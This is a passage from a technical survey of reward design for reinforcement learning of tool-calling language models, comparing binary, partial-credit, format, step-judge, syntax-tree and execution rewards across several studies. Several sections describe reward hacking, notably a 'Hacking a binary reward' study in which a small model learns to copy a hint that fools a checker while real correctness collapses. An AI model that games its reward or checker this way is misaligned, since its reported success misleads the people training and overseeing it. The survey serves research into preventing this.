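A model can raise its score by adding extra items when the answer is a list and the score leaves some of those extras unpenalized. Recall does this with tool calls and per-image mAP does it with boxes, and penalizing the extras largely solved the problem in both cases. Token F1 already includes such a penalty, and training with it produced answers that were only slightly longer. When the answer is a single box, the model can't add items, but IoU still tends to enlarge the box for a different reason. IoU penalizes surplus area, but not enough to outweigh the benefit of covering a target whose position is uncertain.

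Outputs that resemble the reference but don't work are harder to prevent, because a reference doesn't indicate which of its parts matter. A date that is off by a day, a wrong letter in a filter and a reversed comparison each change very little text. There is much less evidence that this problem damages training than there is for surplus. The clearest measured case is the IoU reward that made a model's clicks less accurate. For queries and patches, the reward formulas imply that such errors can score well, but nobody has shown how often trained models make them.

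Answer avoidance belongs to neither group. It has appeared with token F1, but that reward gave no credit for leaving a question unanswered, and agents trained on final answers alone have broken down in other ways. A developer who sees answer avoidance should check what the reward leaves out, such as whether the model searched or answered at all, before replacing the similarity measure.

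## Do binary rewards train better models than partial credit?

Experiments have produced mixed results. In one study of tool calling, models trained with partial credit did clearly better than those trained with an all-or-nothing reward. In another, they did slightly worse, and in a third, they did about equally well on one benchmark and far better on a second. The studies used different models, data and definitions of "binary".

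Qian and colleagues compared ToolRL's graded reward with its coarsest version. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained the Tool-N1 series of tool-calling models at Nvidia and compared a binary reward with two rewards that add fixed bonuses. Ni and colleagues first trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one (distillation), then applied several rewards to it.

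| Experiment and model | Test | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL V3, overall | 36.72% | 46.20% |
| ToolRL, Qwen2.5-3B | BFCL V3, overall | 51.40% | 52.98% |
| ToolRL, Llama-3.2-3B | BFCL V3, overall | 35.95% | 44.10% |
| Tool-N1, Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL, single-turn calls | 84.82% | 83.74% (format bonus) |
| Tool-N1, Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL, single-turn calls | 84.82% | 82.58% (format and function-name bonuses) |
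| STAR, distilled Qwen3-0.6B | BFCL V3, overall | 51.05% | 51.70% (Sim-RL) |
| STAR, distilled Qwen3-0.6B | ACEBench | 35.70% | 53.00% (Sim-RL) |

In Qian and colleagues' all-or-nothing version, the correctness reward is 3 if the whole set of calls matches the reference and −3 otherwise. The separate point for format remains, so the total can take four values. Zhang and colleagues use a strictly binary reward, which is 1 if the output has its reasoning and its calls inside the right tags and every call matches the reference in function name and arguments, and 0 otherwise. Their program parses the calls before comparing them, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

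Ni and colleagues don't give a formula for their binary reward or say how it scores plain-text answers, which would almost never match the reference word for word. The reward gives 0 to the working "a4" and WordPress calls described earlier.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* trained six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with one reward program. The program has a switch for a binary reward in the style of Tool-N1. Results with that setting could have helped show which kind of reward trains better models, but the paper reports none.

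### Where the graded reward gained its points

ToolRL's graded reward led by a similar overall margin on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama, but for different reasons. In the table below, "curated calls" are BFCL's hand-built questions, which the benchmark scores by comparing the parts of each call. Users contributed the live questions, and none of the available functions fits some of them.

| BFCL V3 category | Qwen 1.5B, graded | Qwen 1.5B, all-or-nothing | Llama 3B, graded | Llama 3B, all-or-nothing |
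|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated calls | 77.96% | 76.44% | 74.38% | 52.00% |
| Curated calls, executed | 76.98% | 70.86% | 75.18% | 61.43% |
| Live questions | 60.73% | 41.27% | 56.86% | 48.96% |
| No suitable function | 56.44% | 12.24% | 62.23% | 61.92% |
| Multi-turn tasks | 2.25% | 2.12% | 1.37% | 1.12% |

The Qwen model learned to write calls almost as well with the all-or-nothing reward as with partial credit. It scored lower mainly because it called a function when none was suitable, which also lowered its live score. The Llama model refrained from calling functions equally often under both rewards, but it wrote much worse calls under the all-or-nothing one.

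A low starting score doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning from all-or-nothing rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 16.00% of the curated calls right before training and still reached 76.44%. Llama started slightly higher, at 17.44%, but most of its groups would have contained no success, so sparse reward is a natural explanation for its result.

Qian and colleagues also tried two rewards between these extremes. The milder one still gives a point for each correct value, but gives credit for function names and argument names only if the whole set is right. The stricter one gives credit for a call's arguments only if all of them match. From the most graded reward to the least, overall accuracy was 46.20%, 40.71%, 37.65% and 36.72% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 44.10%, 39.82%, 38.62% and 35.95% for Llama, and 52.98%, 52.06%, 51.36% and 51.40% for Qwen2.5-3B. A decline this orderly is unlikely to be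 pure chance, though it's odd that switching from the most graded reward to the milder intermediate one lowered the 1.5B model's overall accuracy by 5.49 points without lowering its accuracy on curated calls.

The paper doesn't report repeated runs, but another of its experiments offers a rough substitute. That experiment kept the same partial credit and changed only the weights on format and correctness.

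| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, correctness from −3 to 3 | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Graded, correctness from −1 to 1 | 39.47% | 51.76% | 42.47% |
| Graded, weights changed once during training | 38.85% | 50.66% | 41.33% |
| Graded, weights changed gradually | 45.71% | 53.81% | 46.85% |
| All-or-nothing, correctness −3 or 3 | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

For Llama, all four graded runs beat the all-or-nothing run by at least 5 points, which makes the advantage fairly convincing. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lead ranges from 2 to 9 points, and the headline comparison uses the most favourable of the four runs. For Qwen2.5-3B, the lead ranges from −0.7 to 2.4 points, which is little or no difference.

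### Flat bonuses and graded overlap

Zhang and colleagues tested a partial-credit reward that is much cruder than a similarity reward. It gives 0.2 for the correct reasoning format and another 0.2 for the right function names, even if the call as a whole is wrong. A call with one wrong argument out of four gets the same reward as one with all four wrong.

Under GRPO, these bonuses often make no difference. If every rollout in a group has the right format and the right function, each wrong call scores 0.4 and each correct call scores 1. Normalising these scores gives the same result as normalising scores of 0 and 1. The bonuses change the update only when some rollouts in a group get the format or the function wrong, which a 7-billion-parameter model probably does less often as it trains.

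The small gap is therefore unsurprising. The published percentages for live questions fit a test of 1,351 questions. The model trained with the binary reward answered 10 more of them correctly than the model trained with only the format bonus, and 51 more than the model trained with both bonuses. On curated questions, adding the function-name bonus to the format bonus raised accuracy from 87.83% to 88.54%, but the binary reward still scored higher, at 89.25%.

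Changing the training data affected the binary-trained model's score about as much as adding reward bonuses did. Of the two datasets, leaving out xLAM lowered the score by 1.19 points and leaving out ToolACE lowered it by 2.81. Adding the format bonus lowered it by 1.08 points, and adding both bonuses lowered it by 2.24. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

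Zhang and colleagues attribute the binary reward's lead to less reward hacking. They argue that with partial credit, the model may learn superficial cues such as formatting instead of getting the whole call right. This is plausible, because when every call in a group fails, the bonuses still reinforce one with the right function and wrong arguments, but they don't measure whether it happens. A direct test would track the bonuses and the share of fully correct calls during training, and check whether the bonuses ever rise while the share of correct calls stalls or falls.

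A lower test score alone doesn't show reward hacking. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, models given supervised training before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards than models without it but did worse on the benchmarks, even though both were trained with the same reward function. The researchers attributed the worse results to memorisation of the training data.

### The ACEBench result

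Ni and colleagues' 17.3-point gap on ACEBench is the largest of these comparisons, but their gap on BFCL is only 0.65 points. They explain the result by saying that the binary reward penalizes calls that are correct but written differently. This can't be the full explanation, because the same penalty should have hurt performance on BFCL too.

The two benchmarks also differ in format, which may matter more. The training data contain calls in JSON, whereas ACEBench requires a Python-like syntax. Ordinary supervised training on the same data lowered the 0.6B model's ACEBench score from 27.2% to 2.1% because the model could no longer switch from JSON. The score therefore partly measures whether a model can still follow an unfamiliar format. The distilled model scored 39.0% before reinforcement learning. The binary reward lowered this to 35.7%, and Sim-RL raised it to 53.0%. Ni and colleagues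 don't report how many failures were due to syntax, so it isn't clear whether the binary-trained model chose worse calls or only wrote them in the wrong format.

The gap between Sim-RL and the binary reward is too large to dismiss as noise. When Ni and colleagues tried seven settings for the distillation step, the score after Sim-RL ranged from 47.8% to 53.0%. The headline figure is the highest of these, but even the lowest is 12 points above the binary result. Sim-RL also raised ACEBench scores from every 0.6B starting point in the paper, by between 4.8 and 15.8 points. It did not improve the 8-billion-parameter teacher model, whose score went from 72.9% to 72.7%, so the benefit may be specific to very small models.

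The same experiment trained a model with ToolRL's partial-credit reward. It scored 48.59% on BFCL, below the binary reward's 51.05% and slightly below the distilled model before reinforcement learning. On ACEBench it scored 40.50%, between the binary reward and Sim-RL. Ni and colleagues also compared the two graded rewards on a model that had supervised training instead of distillation, and Sim-RL again scored higher, by 3.1 points on BFCL and 9.5 on ACEBench.

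ToolRL's graded reward beat an all-or-nothing reward on BFCL in the paper that introduced it, but lost to one here. The way a reward scores wrong calls can matter as much as whether it gives them partial credit.

### Why the studies may disagree

Model size may explain why the results differ. Partial credit did best on models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, while the binary reward did better at 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues also found that their binary reward improved models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters only a little, and larger ones substantially. However, *MATCH* used the same 7-billion-parameter model as Tool-N1 and found that both of its graded rewards did better than a binary one, so size can't be the whole explanation.

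The amount of training data might explain why the papers' results differ. Qian and colleagues went through their 4,000 examples 15 times, with four rollouts per prompt, and *MATCH* used the same examples and number of rollouts. Zhang and colleagues had about 70,000 examples after cleaning and drew five rollouts for each of the 1,024 prompts in a batch. Losing the groups that a binary reward wastes matters a lot when there are few prompts to learn from, but much less when the next batch brings another thousand. This explanation fits the three papers, but it remains a guess because none of them varied the amount of data under both kinds of reward.

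Reported scores for the same untrained model vary widely. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 66.02% on BFCL's curated calls in Qian and colleagues' ToolRL paper. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, it scores 73.94% in one comparison and 86.46% in another. Differences in the prompt and required output format presumably account for most of this spread. ToolRL's full training raised the model's score to 86.17%, about the same as the higher of Zhang and colleagues' two scores for the untrained model. A model that still has to learn how to write a call has more to gain from partial credit than one that already can.

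The tests also measure different abilities. Zhang and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks and don't report how often their models refrained from calling a tool. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ToolRL's graded reward had its largest lead in refraining from calls, while its lead on curated calls alone was 1.5 points.

Work outside tool calling is just as divided. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gives a reward of 0.5 to repairs that run but don't fully fix the program. With a binary reward, which scores these repairs 0, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25%, and the share of editing commands that succeeded fell from 79.1% to 71.7%. The share of fully correct repairs ended at 47.5%, just below the 48.0% of an earlier GRPO model.

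*Physics-R1* (2026), on the other hand, recommends a binary reward for physics problems with images. It argues that the alternative, a dense reward with five parts, ranks wrong answers partly by their LaTeX formatting, which a model can improve without solving any physics. The two recommendations are compatible because half credit for a program that runs measures progress toward a repair, while credit for LaTeX mostly measures presentation.

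Repeated runs would make all these comparisons easier to judge. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), one dense-reward configuration for mathematics problems scored 6.8 points below GRPO with a reward for the final answer only. It scored lower in all 12 seeds, and the interval around the difference runs from 6.0 to 7.6 points. This result may not carry over to similarity rewards, because the study compares methods at an equal token budget, which puts rewards that need extra generated text at a disadvantage, and similarity rewards need none. Still, the estimate is far more precise than any in the tool-calling comparisons above. For tool use, *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) averages BFCL results over several training seeds and scores format separately from accuracy.

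### Three ways to include format

All three tool-calling studies reward format as well as correctness. ToolRL adds the two rewards, STAR gives credit for correctness only if the format is valid, and Tool-N1 gives its reward only if the format and the tool call are both correct.

The table shows the rewards for four invented rollouts. The wrong calls have nothing in common with the reference, and a missing reasoning block is the only format error. The numbers in brackets are the advantages if the four rollouts form a GRPO group.

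| Rollout | ToolRL (added) | STAR (gate) | Tool-N1 (conjunction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, with reasoning | 4 (+1.15) | 1 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Right call, no reasoning | 3 (+0.82) | −1 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong call, with reasoning | −2 (−0.82) | 0 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong call, no reasoning | −3 (−1.15) | −1 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |

In this group, ToolRL's reward reinforces the right call without reasoning and discourages the well-formed wrong call, while STAR's reward does the reverse. Tool-N1 gives all three failures the same reward.

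They also differ when no rollout gets the call right. If half of the rollouts in such a group have the correct format, ToolRL's and STAR's rewards both push the model toward that format, while Tool-N1's gives no signal. A conjunction therefore works best for a model that can already follow the format. But with an added term, a model can do well while often ignoring the format. In Liu and colleagues' runs with ToolRL's reward, described earlier, Qwen2.5-1.5B still got the format wrong in almost a quarter of its outputs.

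Some developers combine these approaches. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, a readable format earns 0.2, and an output must parse to earn any reward at all. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a format reward of 0.1 that serves as a minimum and isn't added to the score for the answer, so an answer with a token F1 of 0.5 earns 0.5, not 0.6. A model can therefore earn something for format while its answers are worthless, but format adds nothing once its answers score above 0.1.

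### How much should format count?

Qian and colleagues tested the balance between format and correctness rewards by shrinking the correctness range from [−3, 3] to [−1, 1], so that both rewards had the same maximum. Overall accuracy fell from 46.20% to 39.47% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and by less than two points for the other two models. They conclude that correctness should have more weight than format.

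Their other runs make this conclusion doubtful. The two rewards had equal maximums but not equal weights, because correctness still spanned two points and format one. In the run with gradually changing weights, the printed formulas are

$$\text{format: } [-2+p,\; 2-p] \qquad \text{correctness: } [-2-p,\; 2+p]$$

where $p$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The two ranges start out equal, and correctness doesn't reach twice the weight of format until $p = 2/3$. For two thirds of training, then, format counted for more than in the run that scored 39.47%. Even at the end, correctness had only three times the weight of format, compared with six times in the original reward. Yet this run scored 45.71% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and gave the best results of all with the other two models.

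In the run that changed the weights once, correctness had 12 times the weight of format after the first 30 steps, and all three models did worse than with the original reward. Qian and colleagues infer that gradual changes are better than abrupt ones, which may be right. But more weight on correctness did not reliably produce better models in these experiments.

The fall to 39.47% came mainly from questions with no suitable function, where this model's scores varied widely from run to run. Its accuracy on curated function calls was 78.56%, slightly higher than with the original reward.

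### Does rewarding format help by itself?

Requiring a format can change what the model does before it makes a call. When Zhang and colleagues kept the binary reward but stopped requiring reasoning inside dedicated tags, accuracy fell from 84.82% to 81.94%, with most of the loss on live questions. This drop was larger than the effect of either of their partial-credit schemes, and it left the binary reward with lower accuracy than both. A developer who both switches to a binary reward and drops the reasoning requirement could easily blame the reward for a loss caused by dropping the requirement.

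The tags themselves may not have helped. Without the requirement, the model may have reasoned less or stopped reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. More reasoning also isn't always better. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, up to a target of 512, overall accuracy fell from 46.20% to 33.23% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 52.98% to 48.89% for Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama gained less than a point.

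None of the three studies trained a model on the format reward alone, which would be the direct test. The closest evidence is from Qian and colleagues, who trained models on 400 worked examples, a number they chose because it was enough to teach the output format. This supervised training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's overall BFCL accuracy from 19.41% to 40.21%, which is 78% of the gain that ToolRL's reward produced from the same starting point. It raised Llama's accuracy from 22.09% to 41.22%, or 87% of the gain.

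These examples also contained correct calls and reasoning from a stronger model, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on what learning the format alone could contribute. They still suggest that a model that can't yet write calls in the expected format can improve a great deal by learning it. A model that already knows the format has less to gain, and the same 400 examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on API-Bank from 62.48% to 50.59%.

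Benchmark gains after training with a similarity reward can include a large contribution from learning the output format. A run with the format reward alone would separate that contribution from the rest of the gain, which a comparison with the untrained model doesn't do.

### Hacking a binary reward

A model can exploit whatever a binary reward's check leaves out, even though there is no partial credit to exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task to show this. The model is given six digits and must use a table of rules to replace each one with a pair of digits, producing a 12-digit answer. The checker tests only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error in the first ten, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

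They used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and first gave it supervised training on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight rollouts per prompt. On test prompts, averaged over five seeds, the results were:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
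| Answers that were correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All three figures moved in the same direction in every seed. A second starting mixture gave the same pattern, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The checker gives a correct answer and a copied hint the same reward, so it may seem odd that training favoured the hint. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens, using an idealised form of training with exact gradients and tiny steps. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let $c$, $w$ and $r$ be the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. Training raises $q$ exactly when

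$$q\,\lVert w - c \rVert^2 + (w - c) \cdot (c - r) > 0$$

The first term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with $q$. Wrongly accepted answers contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so hacking can reinforce itself. The second term is positive if moving from rejected answers toward correct ones also tends to make the hack more likely relative to the correct answer. If the second term is negative enough, it can stop the hack from spreading.

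In simpler simulations, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, correctness rose throughout training. With 30% wrong, it rose and then fell, and with 50% wrong, it fell from the beginning.

The language-model experiment shows that this kind of collapse is possible, but not how common it is. Moya and colleagues put the exploitable hint in every prompt and trained the model to copy it before reinforcement learning began. Their checker also tests only two of the twelve digits. Exact matching tests almost all of a tool call, so it seldom accepts a wrong call unless the reference is wrong. It usually errs by rejecting a valid call, which Moya and colleagues assume never happens in their analysis.

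Partial credit would have done better on this task. If the reward were the share of correct digits, a copied hint would score about 0.58 on average and a correct answer would score 1, so a group that contained both would push the model toward the correct answer.

Developers can also keep the faulty checker if they can find out whether some of the accepted answers are actually correct. Moya and colleagues prove that the checker's records alone aren't enough to determine this, however long training runs, because correct answers and successful hacks look the same in them. They therefore audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update. The model then reached 95.2% correctness on test prompts, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

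## How do process rewards, syntax checks and execution compare?

Instead of scoring a function call by its similarity to a stored answer, a developer can have another model judge whether the call makes sense, use a program to check it against the function's definition, or have the training system run it and compare the result with what the user wanted. These methods need different data and miss different errors.

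### Judging each step

Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, used a process reward, with a second language model judging each step, to train Gemma 2 models that answer questions with a search engine or a calculator. Their method, SWiRL, has three steps:

1. A model answers questions with the tool, and the program stores every thought, call and result. For 10,000 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, this produced 50,000 records.
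2. The program turns a record with $k$ actions into $k$ training examples, each of which contains everything that came before one action.
3. During training, the model writes its own next action for each example, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores that action in light of the same context. The judge receives no reference answer.

No tools run during training, which saves time, but the judge has to score each call without seeing its result. A sensible search query that would find nothing can earn as much as one that would find the answer.

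The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 67.8% on HotPotQA and from 35.4% to 43.6% on MuSiQue, a similar set of questions that it hadn't trained on. The best training data were records in which a judge had approved every step, whether or not the final answer was right. Smaller models improved on the kind of question they trained on but didn't generalise as well.

### The redundant airport lookup

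Ni and colleagues argue that step judges can reward calls that look valid but are unnecessary. In their example, the user asks for the ICAO code and number of runways of San Francisco airport. The model already looked up the airport in an earlier turn, but it calls `airportstatistics(iata="SFO")` again. The SWiRL judge gives this call 1.0, while Sim-RL gives it 0.0.

Sim-RL gives the redundant call 0.0 because the reference is a text answer and the rollout contains only a call, so ROUGE-L has no text to compare. Sim-RL has no rule against redundant calls, and the score is right only because the reference reflects the earlier conversation. At the start of a conversation, the reference for the same question would probably be the lookup. If the dataset had used that reference here, Sim-RL would have given the redundant call 1.0 and a correct direct answer 0.

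Sim-RL also scores a confident wrong answer far above an unnecessary check. The KLAX reply discussed earlier gets both facts wrong but scores 0.83 against this reference, while the unnecessary check scores 0.0.

Step judges can take context into account. In Goldie and colleagues' SWiRL, the judge receives the whole record up to the call, including earlier tool results. Ni and colleagues attribute the score of 1.0 to ignored context, but they don't explain whether their judge overlooked the earlier turn or never received it. They also call the example reward hacking, but a single call scored too high is only a scoring error, and they don't report whether redundant calls became more common during training.

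Their experiment with the distilled 0.6-billion-parameter model compares the two rewards more directly. On BFCL V3, Sim-RL reached 51.70% and the SWiRL-style reward 51.10%. This gap is too small to mean much, since Sim-RL's score ranged from 50.62% to 51.83% depending on the settings of the distillation step. On ACEBench, Sim-RL reached 53.00% and the SWiRL-style reward only 40.30%, barely above the 39.00% before reinforcement learning. That gap is much harder to dismiss, although part of it may again come from ACEBench's call format. Ni and colleagues don't name the judge model they used, so the result may be due as much to a weak judge as to the method of judging each step.

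### A reward model for tool calls

*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained specifically for tool calls. DeepSeek-R1 labelled each call in 10,000 search rollouts by whether it was necessary for progress and whether its query was well written. A call counted as good only if it met both criteria. A 3-billion-parameter model then learned to predict these labels. It scores a call after reading the result, which SWiRL's judge can't do.

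The necessity label addresses the airport problem, because the labelling instructions say to reject a call if the information is already available. Its effect is visible when Ma and colleagues use one label at a time to train a 3-billion-parameter search agent with PPO:

| Reward | Average accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.75% | – |
| Final answer and quality of calls | 31.07% | 3.96 |
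| Final answer and necessity of calls | 32.29% | 2.82 |
| Final answer and both | 34.93% | 2.75 |

When the judge scored only quality, the agent used nearly four of its five permitted searches and did worse than with no judge. This is better evidence for Ni and colleagues' concern than their own example, because a trained model made more searches when the judge didn't consider whether they were needed.

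Two other step-level rewards also did worse than rewarding the final answer alone, at 30.66% and 31.86%, so a process reward does not always improve results.

The judge caused a different problem under GRPO. Errors build up over a rollout, so later calls tend to score lower. Suppose three rollouts each make a first call that scores 0.9. One stops there, and the others make second calls that score 0.6 and 0.5. Group-level normalisation pools all five scores, which have a mean of 0.76, and gives each first call +0.80 and the second calls −0.92 and −1.49. Even the better second call is penalised, so the easiest way for the model to avoid penalties is to stop after one call.

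Ma and colleagues observed this in training and call it reward hacking. Their remedy is to compare first calls only with first calls and second calls only with second calls. In the example, the three first calls then get 0 and the second calls get +1 and −1. The average number of calls was 2.36 with group-level advantages and 2.72 with turn-level ones, and accuracy was 41.18% and 42.47%. (The caption for the call counts names PPO, but the surrounding text discusses GRPO.)

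The remedy can fail at the end of long rollouts. If only one rollout in the group makes a fourth call, the program has nothing to compare that call with, so the call's score provides no signal.

With turn-level advantages, the judge raised average accuracy on question answering from 42.33% to 43.49% for the 3-billion-parameter agent and from 46.90% to 48.62% for a 7-billion-parameter agent. It made each training step 8.8% longer in a test with PPO. The developer also has to pay for the labels, some of which are wrong. Human annotators who checked 100 rollouts found 89% of the labels correct on each question.

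### Step credit without a step judge

*PORTool* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) runs the tools and has a stronger model judge only the final answer. Rollouts for the same question share their first few steps and then branch. A step's reward depends on the final answers of the branches that pass through it, and is smaller the more steps those branches still needed. A smaller part of the reward depends on format.

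One of their questions asks which of three stocks cost more than 350 euros. A model can convert the three prices to euros, or convert 350 euros to dollars and compare. Either route can earn full credit for its answer, whereas a similarity reward would favour the one the reference uses. The method needs working tools and many branches, and a useless step can still earn credit if a branch through it ends well.

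### Syntax checks

A program can parse a call into an abstract syntax tree, or AST, which separates the function name from the argument names and values. The Berkeley leaderboard, BFCL, uses such a check for many of its single-turn questions. A call passes only if:

- it names the right function
- it includes every required parameter
- each value has the right type
- each value is on a list of accepted values for that question

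If the list for a city contains "New York City" and "NYC", both pass and "Kansas City" fails. This corrects ROUGE-L's ranking, which put "Kansas City" above "NYC". But the checker only compares values with the list, so "New York, NY" fails unless it is listed, even if the weather service would accept it. The checker also rejects a different function that does the same job, unless the question lists that function too.

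The check takes almost no compute and returns pass or fail, so it can serve directly as a binary reward. Ni and colleagues cite *Exploring superior function calls via reinforcement learning* (Hao and colleagues, August 2025) as an example of a binary reward.

The lists of accepted argument values are the hardest part of an AST check to produce. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues note in *TIER* (2026) that the ToolACE and xLAM training sets provide only one annotated solution per request. With one accepted value per argument, an AST check becomes much like the dictionary matching that Tool-N1 uses.

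Kulkarni and colleagues loosened the rule when they adapted these datasets. Required arguments must match the reference exactly, but optional ones need only exist in the function's definition and have the right type. This solves the WordPress problem, because a call that omits a default browser setting now passes. But if `unit` is optional, a weather call with `unit="F"` also passes when the user asks for Celsius.

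They also found that the annotated calls in xLAM often disagree with the function definitions about argument names, types or values. In those cases, a call that follows the definition doesn't match the annotated call. This affects any reward that uses the annotated calls as references, including similarity rewards.

### Syntax trees as a similarity measure

Syntax trees can also produce partial credit. *DHRCL* (2026) compares a Python program $A$ with a reference program $B$ by counting the nodes that have to be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one tree into the other. This count is the tree-edit distance, TED:

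$$\text{similarity} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{TED}(A,B)}{|A|+|B|}\right)$$

The scoring program first renames variables consistently and removes comments, so superficial differences don't affect the score. It also replaces most numbers and strings with placeholders, so `limit = 10` and `limit = 500` count as identical. A 20-node program with a reversed comparison has one changed node and still scores 1 − 1/40 = 0.975.

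This may be reasonable for programs if tests catch the remaining errors. It would be a poor choice for tool calls, because the values usually distinguish a right call from a wrong one, and "Kansas City" would match "New York City" perfectly. Even for programs, adding tree similarity to a reward that already covered tests, syntax and successful execution only raised the average over six coding benchmarks from 49.7 to 50.3.

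### Matching calls turn by turn

Similarity rewards can score individual steps too, if the program works out which reference call each step corresponds to. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, do this with bipartite matching, the same search for the best one-to-one pairing of calls that ToolRL uses, but applied to all the calls in a rollout. The score for a possible pair uses the same ingredients as ToolRL's reward, but it is zero if the function names differ:

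$$S(p,g) = \frac{1 + \text{IoU of argument names} + \text{number of matching values}}{2 + |\text{keys}(g)|}$$

Each paired call receives its score, and each unpaired call receives $-\lambda$, which is 0 in the main experiments. A turn's reward is the average of these values over its calls. The reward for the last turn, which contains the answer, is the answer's token F1.

Suppose the reference contains `find_table(restaurant="Luigi's", day="Friday")` and `book_table(table_id="T7", people=4)`. The model searches correctly, repeats the same search, books T7 for two people, and gives an answer with an F1 of 0.5.

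| Turn | Reward | Reward from this turn on, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct search | 1 | 1.97 |
| 2. Same search again | 0 | 1.08 |
| 3. Booking for two people | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4. Answer | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The last column shows each turn's reward plus all later rewards, with each later reward multiplied by 0.9 for every turn of delay. Training compares each sum with those of other rollouts at the same turn, then adds a second advantage based on the rollout's total, which is 2.25 here.

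The total would still be 2.25 without the repeated search. The only penalty for the repeat is the delay, which lowers the first turn's sum from 2.08 to 1.97. With $\lambda = 0$, the model could also try several values for an argument in separate turns, and the matching would pick the best attempt. This resembles the recall reward in the chemistry experiment.

Qu and colleagues' models didn't develop that habit. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model made 1,373 calls on the test questions, down from 1,593, and the share that succeeded rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. The final-answer reward and the discounting may have been enough to prevent padding. Raising $\lambda$ improved precision, but the model solved slightly less of each task.

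They compared several rewards on two sizes of Qwen3. The scores are averages over three benchmarks of multi-step tool use:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.78 | 33.99 |
| Final answer only | 31.32 | 34.92 |
| ToolRL's, over the whole rollout | 31.82 | 35.36 |
| Share of calls that succeed | 33.82 | 36.61 |
| MatchTIR, shared credit | 34.45 | 38.54 |
| MatchTIR, one-to-one | 36.07 | 39.92 |

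Part of this lead comes from when the model receives credit, and part from adding similarity to the reward for the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.63 on the benchmark that matches the training data when it was rewarded only for the final answer. Adding turn rewards but giving every token in a rollout the same advantage raised the score to 36.86, and adding turn-level advantages raised it to 39.28. About half of the gain came from crediting the specific turns that earned the reward.

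The version with shared credit spreads the reward for one reference call over several attempts. Qu and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it rewards near misses that would fail when executed, while one-to-one matching gives a strict binary signal. Their formula doesn't support this explanation well, since one-to-one matching gives the booking for two people a reward of 0.75. The two versions also weight the final answer differently. As printed, the shared-credit formula gives all the calls together at most 1, while one-to-one matching can give up to 1 for each reference call.

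MatchTIR needs a complete sequence of reference calls, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define for open-ended research. Like other similarity rewards, it can also undervalue valid alternatives, because a different route to the same answer leaves many calls unpaired.

### Rewarding successful execution

Kulkarni and colleagues drop the reference calls and keep only an expected final output. Their reward, TIER, has up to 10 points, which they scale to a range from 0 to 1:

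| Part | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The program can parse the whole sequence of calls |
| Function names | 1 | Every function exists |
| Argument names | up to 1 | Minus 0.25 for each mismatch with the definitions |
| Argument types | up to 1 | Minus 0.25 for each mismatch |
| Execution | 1 | Every call runs without an error |
| Answer | 5 | The final output matches the expected one |

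An unreadable sequence earns nothing, and one invented function name removes all three points for names, arguments and types.

One of their examples shows how this improves on a similarity reward. A user wants Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. The model can find the restaurants and then filter them by cuisine and rating in either order. Each filter takes the previous call's output as an argument, so changing the order changes two argument values.

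| Output | ToolRL | Sim-RL | TIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filters in the opposite order | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Same order, but `cuisine="Chinese"` | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

ToolRL's scores are fractions of its maximum, and Sim-RL's use the tokeniser described earlier. ToolRL's reward scores the search for the wrong cuisine above the valid alternative. Sim-RL ranks the two correctly, but only because the names of the intermediate results, such as `API_RESPONSE_0`, share most of their words.

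### What a call earns if it runs but does the wrong thing

TIER gives 5 of the 10 points to a sequence of valid calls that runs without errors but produces the wrong output, as the last row of the table shows.

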